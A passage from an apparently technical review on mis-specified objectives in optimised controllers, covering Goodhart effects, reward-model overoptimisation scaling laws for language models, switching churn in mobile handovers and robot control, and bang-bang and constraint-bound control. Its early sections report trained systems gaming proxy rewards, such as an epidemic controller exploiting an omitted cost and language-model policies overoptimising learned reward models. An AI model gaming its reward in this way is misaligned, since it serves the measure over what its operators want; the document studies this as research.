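Stopping early enough to protect every reward within θ sacrifices possible gains, because further training would not have harmed most of those rewards. Suppose the true reward in the example is 0.2x + y, which is also 34 degrees from the proxy. It is 1.2 at the stopping point and would have reached 3 with further training. In the experiments, early stopping lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment, and less when θ was small. A designer can estimate θ if there is a slow or costly way to judge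 true performance, such as expert review. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and in the worst case training does as much harm as it would without the rule. The frequencies are also hard to calculate in large systems. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a decline matters more than average performance.

### Sudden falls in more capable controllers

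In the three-outcome example, the true value falls smoothly as β shrinks. It would fall abruptly if the system instead became able to produce more outcomes. Under full optimisation, a small network that could not produce the third outcome would end at the first, which has a true value of 0.9. A slightly larger network that could produce the third outcome would end there, reducing the true value to 0.4 while the proxy rose only from 0.62 to 0.64.

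The four sudden drops in true reward that Pan and colleagues found in 2022 are jumps of this kind. Their networks varied in size by two to four orders of magnitude, and the larger ones could represent more policies. Three of the drops were in traffic control, where one proxy penalised lane changes too little, another replaced journey time with speed, and a third recorded speed only near the slip road. The fourth was in epidemic policy, where the proxy left out political cost. By imposing restrictions before hospitals came under visible strain, the larger network kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low. A real government that did this would be imposing strict rules when the public could see little need for them.

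Insulin dosing was the only harmful case without a sudden change. Its proxy measured the patient's health risk but not the cost of treatment. Harm can therefore occur with or without a sudden change in controllers that act on a simulated physical process. There are too few cases to tell which is more common.

Pan and colleagues also varied capabilities other than network size. When they let the traffic controller set accelerations more finely, the proxy score stayed about the same and the true reward fell. More testing in the epidemic simulation had a similar, smaller effect. An operator who watched only the proxy would have missed the decline in both cases. In the video game, a proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement rose with the true reward at first, but with longer training it kept rising while the true reward fell. Their summary table, which is based mainly on network size,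 lists an underweighted movement penalty in that game as harmless. A proxy that is harmless as one capability increases can apparently still fail as another does.

### The measured curve

More exact measurements of the decline come from language models, where researchers can train a proxy of any chosen quality. These systems answer a prompt and stop, so the results concern optimisation in general and provide little evidence about feedback. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) asked how far a developer can push a model towards answers that a learned score of human preferences rates highly. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" scoring model in place of people. They then trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers.

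They optimised against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b for constants fitted to the data, the curves are:

gold score = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling;

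gold score = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The first curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The second peaks at log d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. The second formula cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for n up to 1,000, and it then fitted new measurements for n up to 60,000.

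Larger proxies gave higher peaks, and the constants changed smoothly with proxy size. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method does not carry over to the other. Within reinforcement learning, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier.

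One result seems to conflict with the findings on traffic and epidemics. Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one peaked at almost the same KL divergence and showed about the same gap between proxy and gold score. However, they compared models at equal distances from their starting points, whereas Pan and colleagues compared agents at the end of training. A larger network could be no more dangerous at a given distance and still reach behaviour that a smaller one cannot. This remains a conjecture, because Gao and colleagues compared only two model sizes.

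Later work supports the shape of the curve more firmly than its exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate scoring model. The reinforcement-learning curve also fitted the results of these methods, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n form, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning curve, so these data are not enough to choose between the two formulas.

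Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model the true values of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, any given answer suits a prompt with probability p, and the developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers. A policy with KL divergence K from a starting policy that knows nothing about the values can then gain at most

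σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Each term in the minimum is a separate limit on the gain. A policy that moves a distance K from one that chooses blindly can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information. The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the policy has no information about the rest. Its gain therefore cannot exceed the expected gap between the best of those 2pM answers and the average, and this gap grows very slowly with the number of answers. If p is 0.01, increasing the number of comparisons a hundredfold, from 10,000 to a million, raises the limit by just over a third, from 3.3σ to 4.5σ.

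In practice, K should grow in step with log(pM). A lower limit gives up improvement that the data could support, and a higher one risks optimising the proxy's errors. The formula bounds what the best policy could gain, so it describes a plateau. A developer who keeps optimising a fixed proxy past that point can still end up below the plateau.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold score depends on the amount of data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The score closely followed √(log M), with R² (the share of variation that a fitted curve accounts for) between 0.95 and 0.99. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. Log M fitted better than either. The tests could not separate it from √(log M) for the smallest proxy, but √(log M) fitted better for the two larger proxies, trained on error-free labels. The experiments selected or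 reweighted sampled answers, and the rule has not yet been tested with reinforcement learning or real human preferences.

### Which tail is heavier

The simple model of regressional Goodhart, with independent, normally distributed noise, cannot explain why these curves fall, because selection always helps on average in that model. Gao and colleagues note this and conclude that the noise must have another distribution or that another form of Goodhart's law is at work.

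*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) follows up the first possibility. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of a value above x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential in x. For example, an exponentially distributed error with a mean of 0.1 exceeds 1 about once in 22,000 cases and practically never exceeds 10. A positive heavy-tailed error with the same mean, whose chance of exceeding x is 1/(1 + 5x)³, exceeds 1 once in 216 cases and 10 about once in 133,000.

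Suppose half the candidate policies in a large pool are good (true value 1) and the other half are useless (true value 0). Each proxy score is the true value plus an independent error, and the operator keeps only candidates that score above a threshold. The heavy-tailed error gives the following results.

| Threshold | Share of candidates kept | Average true value of those kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.50 |
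| 1 | 50% | 0.995 |
| 2 | 0.27% | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.008% | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.0009% | 0.58 |

A good candidate needs an error of 9 to pass the threshold of 10, and a useless one needs an error of 10. If the error is heavy-tailed, these are almost equally likely, so passing is weak evidence of merit. If the error is exponential, the good candidate is about 22,000 times as likely to pass as the useless one at every threshold above 1, and the average true value of the candidates that pass stays constant. If the error is normal, the good candidate's advantage grows as the threshold rises.

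El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove, for several continuous distributions, how the correlation between proxy and goal among the top-scoring candidates changes as the selected fraction shrinks towards zero. If goal and error are both normal, the correlation goes to zero extremely slowly. If the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the correlation reaches zero and the true value levels off, which they call weak Goodhart. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation turns negative and further selection does harm, which they call strong Goodhart. For such errors, they suggest as a rough limit that keeping a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation, may be counterproductive. This limit is about half of the candidates when ρ is 0.9 and about one in seven when ρ is 0.99.

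A heavy tail in the goal has the opposite effect, because an extreme score then usually reflects real merit. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) describe later work by Majka and El-Mhamdi that drops the independence assumption and calls this the benign case. Maier et al. take the results to suggest that the outcome depends mainly on how heavy one tail is relative to the other, though the proofs cover only particular families of distributions.

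The damage in the table is limited because the error is independent of the goal. Heavy selection brings the average back towards 0.5, its level with no selection, but never below it. Selection can do worse than no selection only if the largest errors favour bad candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error has the same mean and variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is thickest at the worst levels. The expected true value then falls without limit as selection increases. Gans's example is similar on a smaller scale, since the worst outcome has the largest spurious score.

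Maier and colleagues argue that strong Goodhart is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Nobody can write down the true goal of such a system, so nobody can check the tail of the error, and the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves out. Being unable to check the tail is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the tail is heavy. This concern is also weaker for a narrow controller, whose operator can often measure true performance on a sample of policies. In the phone network, the error from handovers cannot exceed 1.1 megabits per second if a phone switches at most once a second, and an error with an upper limit has no heavy tail in the strict sense. For such systems, it matters more whether the largest errors are big compared with the real differences between policies, and whether they favour bad policies.

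A heavy-tailed error in a score is also different from tail concentration. The error is how far the proxy misjudges each of many candidate policies, while tail concentration is about how one policy's losses are spread over events or people. A simulator bug might greatly overstate the throughput of a few policies, even though the real shortfall under each of them is spread evenly across all phones. An operator might also measure average throughput perfectly and still choose a policy that cuts off the five phones at the edge of the cell. The two problems can occur together when a short trial misses a rare, very large loss, because the trial then overstates the policy's average by a wide margin.

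## Churn from objectives that treat switching as free

In the first phone example, the better of the two stations changed every second. If the better option changes at random instead, we can still calculate how often a controller with no penalty for switching will switch, and when it would do better to keep its current option.

### Following noise between two equal options

Suppose a controller chooses between options A and B at every step. Let D be the value of B minus the value of A. D is drawn independently at each step from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so neither option is better in the long run. The reward includes only the current value of the chosen option. Since no choice affects later values of D, the policy with the highest total reward always chooses the option with the higher current value.

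The lead at one step gives no information about the lead at the next, so this policy switches on half of all steps. Compared with staying on A, it gains D whenever D is positive and nothing otherwise. The average gain is

E[max(D, 0)] = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4σ per step.

If each switch carries a penalty c, the policy also incurs an average penalty of c/2 per step. When c is more than about 0.8σ, this penalty exceeds the gain, and the controller would do better never to switch.

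In the phone example, suppose that both base stations average 10 megabits per second, that D has a standard deviation of 1, and that the controller decides once a second. Always taking the faster station raises the average rate to 10.4. If each handover interrupts the data for 50 milliseconds, the phone still receives 10.14, so switching every other second is worthwhile. At 100 milliseconds it receives 9.88, which is worse than staying on one station. The break-even interruption is about 77 milliseconds. For longer interruptions, more training would not help, because the policy is already the best one for its reward.

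This calculation assumes that the measured leads are real. If A and B are always equally good and D is only measurement error, the gain of 0.4σ exists only in the readings, and any switching cost makes the policy worse than never switching. This is the selection effect behind the optimiser's curse, repeated at every step. Most readings mix real differences with error. If the real differences and the errors have equal variance, as in the earlier example of regressional Goodhart, only half of a measured lead is real on average, so with a switching cost of c, switching is worthwhile only when the measured lead exceeds 2c.

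### What a hysteresis margin saves and what it costs

Hysteresis permits a switch only when the alternative leads by a set margin. With a margin of 2σ, the controller in the example switches about once every 44 steps instead of every other step. The next table compares each margin with never switching, assuming that the leads are real.

| Margin | Steps with a switch | Gain per step before costs | Net gain if a switch costs 0.5σ | Net gain if a switch costs 2σ |
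|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.40σ | 0.15σ | −0.60σ |
| 0.5σ | 31% | 0.35σ | 0.20σ | −0.27σ |
| 1σ | 16% | 0.24σ | 0.16σ | −0.08σ |
| 2σ | 2.3% | 0.05σ | 0.04σ | 0.01σ |

The best margin in this case equals the loss from a switch. The controller's current choice does not affect its prospects from the next step onwards, so it should switch exactly when the alternative's present lead exceeds that loss. A margin of 2σ is therefore right when a switch loses 2σ, but if a switch loses only 0.5σ, a controller with that margin misses most of the available gain.

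A margin also delays the response to real change. Suppose B becomes permanently better than A by σ, and each reading of the difference still has an error with standard deviation σ. A controller without a margin moves to B after 1.2 steps on average, but it keeps returning to A by mistake. It spends 16 per cent of its steps there and switches in 27 per cent of steps. A controller with a margin of 2σ takes 6.3 steps on average to move to B, but then switches in only about 0.3 per cent of steps.

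Even if switching carried no penalty, the margin would make up for the delay it causes once B's advantage had lasted about 35 steps. If the advantage is shorter than that, the delay loses more than the mistakes would have, unless the switching penalty is large. Small improvements also take longer to act on, with an average wait of 15 steps if B is better by only half of σ.

### Handovers that go back and forth

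Mobile networks have long used a rule of this kind, which engineers call A3. A phone changes station only when a neighbour's signal beats the current one by a set margin for a set time. Requiring the lead to last has much the same effect as widening the margin. In the example, two successive readings both show a lead of at least 1σ by chance 2.5 per cent of the time, about as often as a single reading shows a lead of at least 2σ.

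*AI-Driven Multi-Modal Adaptive Handover Control Optimization for O-RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) compared this rule with three alternatives in simulation. It simulated 100 users, from pedestrians to trains and drones, moving through a dense city for 20 seconds, and repeated the run 30 times.

| Method | Ping-pong rate | Mean throughput (megabits per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller from earlier work | 12.64% | 78.48 |
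| Load balancing with fixed thresholds | 11.29% | 75.23 |
| A3 with fixed margin and waiting time | 0% | 74.11 |
| Predictive controller | 0% | 77.10 |

Wadud and colleagues attribute the ping-pong to the earlier learned controller and the load balancer reacting directly to momentary signal strength or load. A3 avoided it because its margin and waiting time ruled out switches on brief fluctuations. Their own controller forecasts each user's position at the next step and each station's signal strength there, then ranks the stations by that forecast. A station that leads only because of a momentary fluctuation should then rank low.

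Forecasting could avoid the delay that a margin causes, since a good forecast lets a controller switch early for a lasting change and ignore a brief one. The comparison does not establish that it worked that way, because the predictive controller's stated objective also subtracts a penalty for every handover and a further penalty for every ping-pong. Those penalties could have produced the result without the forecasts. The forecasts were also rough, with a typical error of 7.35 decibels. In preliminary tests, the learned part of the controller reduced ping-pong by only about 12 per cent compared with a baseline without prediction.

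The throughput figures are too uncertain to rank the methods because their 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap, so the ping-pong handovers produced no detectable gain in speed in this simulation. The handover rate figures are hard to use because the text contradicts them on whether the predictive controller switches more or less often than A3.

Load balancing with fixed thresholds, which involves no learning, had nearly as much ping-pong as the learned controller. Reacting to momentary values is enough to cause churn, whether the rule is hand-written or learned.

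The time a switch takes varies widely in practice. Kalntis, Lutu and colleagues recorded a week of handovers in a European network with more than 40 million users (*Smooth Handovers via Smoothed Online Learning*, 2025). A typical handover within 4G, or within the early form of 5G that runs on a 4G core, took about 50 milliseconds. Handovers to 3G took 400 to 950 milliseconds, and those to 2G took 750 to 1,100. In the phone example, where the break-even point is 77 milliseconds, always taking the faster station would be right for the typical handover but badly wrong for a move to 3G.

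Kalntis and colleagues then tested a controller whose objective charges for this delay. At each step it maximises

(throughput term) − γ × (handover delay),

where the throughput term uses the logarithm of each phone's rate, so that it also favours fairness, and γ sets the weight of the delay. They simulated 1,000 moving phones and 25 base stations, using signal measurements from a real city district. A rival rule that always chose the station with the best recent signal, and ignored handover delay, scored 4.4 per cent higher on throughput. Its total score was 39 per cent lower when γ was 5 and 171 per cent lower when γ was 20. A fall of more than 100 per cent means that the delay charges exceeded the whole throughput term. The size of these losses depends on the chosen values of γ, so they are not an estimate of what a typical operator loses.

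The records of individual phones show the effect more directly. When γ was 5, one phone switched between two stations five times, although the second was only slightly and briefly better. When γ was 20, the same phone stayed on one station throughout.

An objective can include a switching cost and still be mis-specified in how it measures that cost. A version of the controller that counted handovers but treated slow and fast ones alike had 68 times the delay cost of the full version when γ was 5 and 80 times when γ was 20.

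### Oscillating actions in robots and vehicles

A motor controller sets a continuous quantity such as torque rather than picking from a list, so its churn takes the form of rapid oscillation. Researchers usually measure this by splitting the control signal into frequencies and averaging their strengths, with more weight on higher frequencies. A lower score means smoother control, but scores cannot be compared across tasks.

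Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) gave an early demonstration on hardware in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, CAPS, adds two penalties during training, one when actions at successive moments differ and one when actions in similar states differ. They flew a small four-rotor drone with a CAPS-trained controller and compared that controller with a conventional hand-tuned one and with the best available example of Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller.

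| Controller | Current drawn (amperes) | Tracking error (degrees per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned | 8.07 | 5.01 |
| Neuroflight | 22.87 | 5.19 |
| CAPS, average of ten trained controllers | 4.86 | 9.28 |

Mysore and colleagues describe the fall from 22.87 to 4.86 amperes as a reduction of almost 80 per cent in power consumption. Flight became less accurate, though they judged the error acceptable. Neuroflight's oscillation can be called churn because it brought no visible benefit. The hand-tuned controller followed the pilot's commands slightly better on about a third of the current.

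Neuroflight's designers worked hard on rewards that would produce smooth control, but the controller still oscillated on the real drone. The cause isn't fully clear, but Mysore and colleagues suspect that training had fitted the controller too closely to the simulator. A reward that discourages oscillation in simulation may not do so on hardware that behaves differently.

*ZAPS-DA* (Shamass, 2026) offers a reward-based explanation for oscillating steering in vehicles. A car's inertia smooths out fast steering commands, so steady steering and rapid alternation around the same average leave the car in nearly the same position and earn nearly the same reward. Training therefore does little to favour either. Switching raises the phone's proxy score, but in the car it is neither rewarded nor penalised, so the oscillation can persist.

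Averaging the controller's recent commands before they reach the steering reduces churn but adds delay. Shamass calculates that matching his method's smoothness this way would delay the steering by about 0.84 seconds, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 25 metres. He avoids most of this delay by filtering during training, when each recorded action can be smoothed using the actions before and after it. A second network then learns to produce the smoothed action from the current observation alone, and this network drives the car.

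In one driving simulator, the method reduced steering jitter by a factor of 14 to 21 and lowered the average reward by 6.3 per cent, though the drop in reward was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. More worryingly, in a further test smoothing raised the crash rates of all three separately trained controllers, by 9.3, 3.3 and 2.7 percentage points. The statistical evidence is mixed, but Shamass treats the increase as real. Filtering the accelerator and brake weakens the sudden braking that a car needs in traffic. When he applied the wide steering filter to the brake as well, the smoothed controller crashed in 39 per cent of episodes, against 13 per cent for the unsmoothed controller from the same training run. Hysteresis has the same drawback, because a rule that suppresses brief changes will also suppress some that matter.

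In his second simulator, whose reward mildly favours steady driving, the same method cut steering jitter by a factor of 8 to 45 with no significant change in reward. Failures fell from three to one in 150 episodes, which is too few to support a claim about safety.

Two other methods from 2026 add the smoothness objective directly to the controller's training. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, train the controller to keep each action close to the one predicted from the previous state, and penalise abrupt changes in the direction or speed of movement from one action to the next. Across six simulated tasks, this lowered the oscillation score by an average of 43.3 per cent with PPO and 27.9 per cent with SAC, two standard training algorithms.

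*DAMPER* (Ko, Goo and Hong, 2026) computes two separate adjustments to the controller at each training step, one that raises the estimated return and one that makes successive actions more alike. When the two conflict, it removes the part of the smoothness adjustment that would lower the return. The method was tested on six tasks, including the simulated legged robots Hopper and Walker and the simulated spacecraft LunarLander, with two training algorithms, one of which was TD3. Oscillation fell in all 12 combinations of task and algorithm, but the effect on return varied.

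| Study | Task and algorithm | Oscillation score | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ko and colleagues | Hopper, TD3 | 3.061 → 0.240 | 3604 → 3078 |
| Ko and colleagues | Walker, TD3 | 1.937 → 0.346 | 4596 → 4275 |
| Ko and colleagues | LunarLander, TD3 | 1.815 → 0.313 | 205.5 → 266.4 |
| Kwak and Hwang | Hopper, PPO | 1.709 → 0.179 | 2902 → 2691 |
| Kwak and Hwang | Walker, PPO | 1.764 → 0.345 | 2654 → 3128 |
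| Kwak and Hwang | Robot arm lifting a cube, PPO | 2.315 → 0.926 | 136.1 → 134.0 |

Returns vary a good deal between training runs, so the small differences mean little, but the loss of about 15 per cent on Hopper in Ko and colleagues' test is larger. Their method also needs the step that removes conflicts, because without it Hopper's oscillation score fell further, to 0.053, but its return collapsed to 317. A motionless robot would have a perfect oscillation score, so the score is useful only alongside a measure of how well the robot does its task.

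These returns do not include wear on motors or gears, so whether a much smoother signal is worth losing 15 per cent of the return depends on what that wear costs, just as the choice to switch depended on whether c exceeded 0.8σ. Neither study measured wear, and both ran only in simulation. They show how much oscillation a designer can remove for a given loss of return, but not how much of it was worth removing.

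Smoothing sometimes improves task performance. When a simulated robot arm had to reach a target, Kwak and Hwang's method lowered the oscillation score by 31.3 per cent and the average distance from the target from 0.90 to 0.62 centimetres. The smoother controller also scored higher on the objective, so an objective that rewarded oscillation would poorly explain the oscillation in cases like this.

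### Policies that change during training

The training process also causes churn. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied agents that learn Atari video games by estimating the value of each action and taking the one with the highest estimate. They compared each agent's preferred actions before and after a single update to its neural network. One update, typically from 32 recorded moves, changed the preferred action in about 10 per cent of states. When they asked more than 50 specialists how many updates a change of that size would take, the median answer was 1,000.

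Most of these changes in the agent's preferred action were not improvements. Late in training on the game Pong, when the agent's performance had stopped changing, each update still changed its preferred action in about 5 per cent of states. Over a full training run of ten million updates, the agent's preferred action in an average state would change about a million times.

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, explain how an update can alter actions in states that it did not use. Let Q be the network's estimate of an action's value and θ its weights. After a small update on one example x, the estimate for a different example y changes by approximately

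α × δ(x) × [∇Q(y) · ∇Q(x)],

where α is the step size, δ(x) is the error that the update is correcting, and ∇Q lists how strongly the estimate depends on each weight in θ. The term in square brackets is large when x and y depend on the same weights in similar ways. In a table with a separate entry for every state and action, it would be zero, and correcting one entry would leave the others alone.

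Small changes matter most when two actions are almost equally good. If a network values them at 5.00 and 4.98, an update elsewhere that adds 0.01 to the first and 0.04 to the second reverses the choice. These effects can also compound. According to Tang and Berseth, unintended changes in the value estimates alter the actions the policy learns to prefer, and unintended changes in the policy alter the values the network learns next. They propose an extra training term that limits changes to the network's outputs on a separate batch of data, and report that it reduces churn and improves learning in several kinds of reinforcement learning.

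Correcting the reward to penalise switching might reduce this problem but would not remove it, because the network would still share its weights between states. Schaul and colleagues found less churn where the gap between the best and second-best action was larger, and a switching penalty would widen the gap between keeping the current setting and changing it. None of these studies tested whether such a penalty reduces churn.

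Churn during training may also be useful. An agent has to try different actions to learn, so designers usually make it act at random some of the time. Schaul and colleagues found that in many games their agents learned well without this randomness after a brief initial phase, apparently because their preferred actions changed so often. When the agents also had to act on an older copy of the network, refreshed only occasionally, performance collapsed in most games. Refreshing the copy about every thousand updates preserved most of the benefit, so exploration needs far less churn than training produces.

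The benefit is harder to claim for a controller in service. Once an operator fixes the controller's weights, its policy no longer changes, though it may still switch actions as its measurements change. If it keeps learning while it runs a real network or machine, every reversal in how it ranks actions can change a real setting, and the operator bears the consequences.

### Which cause is at work

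Churn from a missing switching penalty can be predicted from the reward, but even a careful reading of the reward would miss churn from noisy updates and shared weights, which depends on the network and the training method.

The simplest way to test whether continued training is causing the excess switching is to keep the controller running with its weights frozen. If the switching stops, continued training was the cause. If it persists, the ongoing updates cannot be responsible, although earlier training may have produced a policy that takes very different actions in similar states.

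Kalntis and colleagues provide the best evidence that the objective is a cause of churn. When they raised γ, the weight on delay, from 5 to 20 and kept the same learning method, one phone stopped switching. That method adjusts the assignment of phones to stations directly, with no neural network, so shared network weights cannot explain the switching.

Schaul and colleagues took agents that had already learned to play well and continued training them on a fixed set of data. Churn stayed high, which rules out the agents' changing experience as the main cause. It also stayed high when they trained the network to predict recorded outcomes instead of its own shifting estimates. Churn fell sharply when they allowed only a linear model to learn, although the game and its reward were the same.

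An experiment by Mysore and colleagues shows that training can also make a finished controller's actions oscillate. The controller had to move a point to a target on a line, and each action moved the point by exactly the chosen amount. The best policy is to move by the remaining distance and then stop. Trained controllers instead tended to jump between near-extreme actions and oscillated around the target. There was no noise for them to follow, and oscillating made the tracking worse. The smooth policy therefore already scored better on the objective, but the training algorithms failed to find it.

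A smoothing method's effect on the original reward can also help show whether a controller oscillates because oscillation raises its proxy score. If so, forcing the controller to be smoother should lower that score. When Shamass tested CAPS in a driving simulator, its two versions cut steering jitter by factors of 2.0 and 3.2 and raised the average reward from 252 to 292 and 282, respectively. The original controller had evidently not found the best policy for its own reward. A fall in reward, as on Hopper, is harder to interpret because a smoothness penalty can remove both oscillation that raises the reward and quick reactions the task needs.

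None of these studies compared the same controller trained with and without a penalty for switching, using a method in both cases to limit unintended changes during training. That comparison would be a more direct test, because the difference in churn would measure how much of it comes from the objective.

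## Boundary instability in optimised controllers

A controller can operate close to a switching point or a limit for a long time before anything goes wrong. Optimisation can bring it there in three ways. A linear objective makes an extreme action the best one. If a constraint limits performance, the best operating point lies on that constraint. A controller that is optimal for an assumed model may become unstable when the real system differs slightly from the model. Each problem has a different remedy, and fixing one may not fix the others.

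### Linear objectives and corner solutions

Suppose a controller divides one unit of capacity between two uses, x and y, so that x + y = 1 and neither is negative. It maximises 1.00x + 0.99y. Capacity adds slightly more to this total when assigned to x, so the best choice is (1, 0). If a new measurement swaps the two weights, each weight changes by only 0.01, but the best choice becomes (0, 1) and all of the capacity moves to y.

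The solution lies at a corner because the gain from moving each unit of capacity is constant. Subtracting 0.05(x² + y²) from the objective makes that gain shrink as more capacity moves. The best choice is then (0.55, 0.45) with the original weights and (0.45, 0.55) after the swap, so the same measurement moves only a tenth of the capacity. With a penalty of k(x² + y²) and a difference d between the weights, the best x is ½ + d/(4k) until it reaches the corner at d = 2k. Here k = 0.05, so the penalty doesn't change the choice when one use's weight is higher by 0.1 or more.

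The penalised choice scores 0.9955 on the original objective instead of 1.00. The jump also loses little, since a controller that misreads the weights and picks the wrong corner still scores 0.99. The harm comes from effects the objective omits, such as the disruption of moving everything at once, and a hysteresis margin could also prevent much of that.

### Bang-bang control

Engineers call a controller bang-bang if it always acts at one extreme or the other, such as full throttle or full brake. In the point-moving experiment of Mysore and colleagues, trained controllers were almost bang-bang even though a smooth policy scored better. In other tasks, extreme actions score better on the objective.

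Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, work out when this happens. In their model, the state s changes at the rate f(s) + g(s)a, where the action a lies between −1 and 1. The controller collects a reward that depends on the state, minus an action cost c(a). By Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard result in optimal control, the best action at each moment maximises

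m·a − c(a),

where m is the value, in future reward, of a small push in the positive direction. If actions are free, this expression is linear in a, and the sign of m alone decides between −1 and 1. The best actions under three costs are as follows.

| Value of a push, m | No action cost | Cost equal to the size of a | Cost equal to a² |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −1 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
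| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A penalty equal to the size of the action removes the jump at m = 0 but creates new jumps at m = −1 and m = 1, where the action goes from zero to full strength. With the quadratic penalty, the action changes gradually and still reaches full strength when a push is valuable enough.

Seyde and colleagues tested how far this matters for learned controllers by restricting the actions they could choose. A controller for a simulated robot usually draws each motor command from a normal distribution, which covers the whole range. They replaced this with a Bernoulli distribution that allows only the minimum and maximum. They tried the change with four training algorithms (PPO, SAC, MPO and DreamerV2) on eight simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, including swinging up a pole on a cart, spinning an object with a finger,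 and making two-legged and four-legged robots walk or run.

The restricted controllers generally performed about as well as the ordinary ones. With the restriction, SAC did worse on the pole tasks and DreamerV2 did badly on the finger task. Seyde and colleagues found that many of the ordinary controllers trained with MPO had also settled on extreme actions, most clearly on the finger, walker and four-legged tasks.

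The rewards for six of the eight tasks do not penalise action. The pole swing-up reward includes a quadratic action penalty, and the ordinary controller used extreme actions to swing the pole up and near-zero actions to keep it upright. The restricted controller could also balance the pole, but it kept incurring the penalty. On the walker and four-legged tasks, adding a quadratic penalty made actions smaller, and penalising the difference between successive actions made them smoother. Both results fit the theory.

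The penalties made the four-legged robot perform worse on the original reward. In versions of the pole and walker tasks that rewarded only success, the ordinary controllers learned to avoid the action cost by doing very little, and never found the reward.

Under sensor noise, delays and dropped signals, controllers restricted to extreme actions lost about as much performance as ordinary ones, and action penalties improved robustness only slightly. Seyde and colleagues suggest that the robots' own dynamics smoothed out the jumps between actions. Wear and heat would matter on real hardware, but in these tests a linear objective was a better predictor of the form of the actions than of task failure.

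### When an extreme action is right

Full force is often the provably best choice when the aim is to finish as soon as possible. Suppose a cart at rest must travel 1 metre and stop, and can accelerate or brake at up to 1 metre per second squared. The fastest way is to accelerate fully for one second and then brake fully for one second. This behaviour does not indicate a faulty objective if finishing quickly is the real aim.

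An engineer can distinguish such cases by adding the omitted costs, such as energy and wear, to the objective and checking whether the extreme action still wins. It also matters how often small errors decide which extreme the controller takes. The force on the cart changes direction once, but a controller that holds a pole upright using only full force left or right stays near its switching point all the time, so each measurement error can reverse the action. The problem can be even worse in continuous time. If m stays at zero for a while, the maximum principle does not determine the action, and a bang-bang controller may have to switch infinitely often to follow the best path, which engineers call chattering.

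Even when an extreme control setting is justified, it leaves no margin for correcting errors. If the cart's brakes deliver only 0.95 metres per second squared, it passes the 1-metre mark at 0.22 metres per second and stops 2.6 centimetres further on. The controller cannot correct this by braking harder because it is already braking fully. The overshoot is harmless on an open track, but if there is a wall at the mark, the designer could plan to brake at 90 per cent of full strength. This lengthens the trip from 2 seconds to 2.05 and leaves some braking force for corrections.

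### Constraints that hold back performance

When only a limit stops the score from rising, the highest permitted score lies on that limit. Suppose a furnace earns more with every extra degree, but its lining deteriorates above 900 degrees. The temperature varies around its set point with a continuous, symmetric distribution. An optimiser that ignores this variation chooses a set point of 900, so the furnace spends half its time above the limit. Lowering the set point reduces that time.

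| Set point (degrees) | Margin in standard deviations | Time above the limit | Income given up per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0 | 50% | €0 |
| 896 | 1 | 16% | €40 |
| 893.4 | 1.645 | 5% | €66 |
| 890.7 | 2.326 | 1% | €93 |
| 887.6 | 3.09 | 0.1% | €124 |

A margin reduces performance by its width multiplied by the performance lost per unit of distance from the limit. Whether the margin is worthwhile depends on the damage from a violation. Among set points at or below 900, the one with a 5 per cent violation rate is the most profitable if an hour above the limit costs about €390. If an hour costs less than about €100, the furnace should run at the limit. Operating at a limit therefore indicates mis-specification only when the objective omits or understates the damage.

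The percentages are also correct only if the distribution is normal. If the engineer knows only the standard deviation, a margin of 1.645 standard deviations guarantees only that violations occur at most about 27 per cent of the time.

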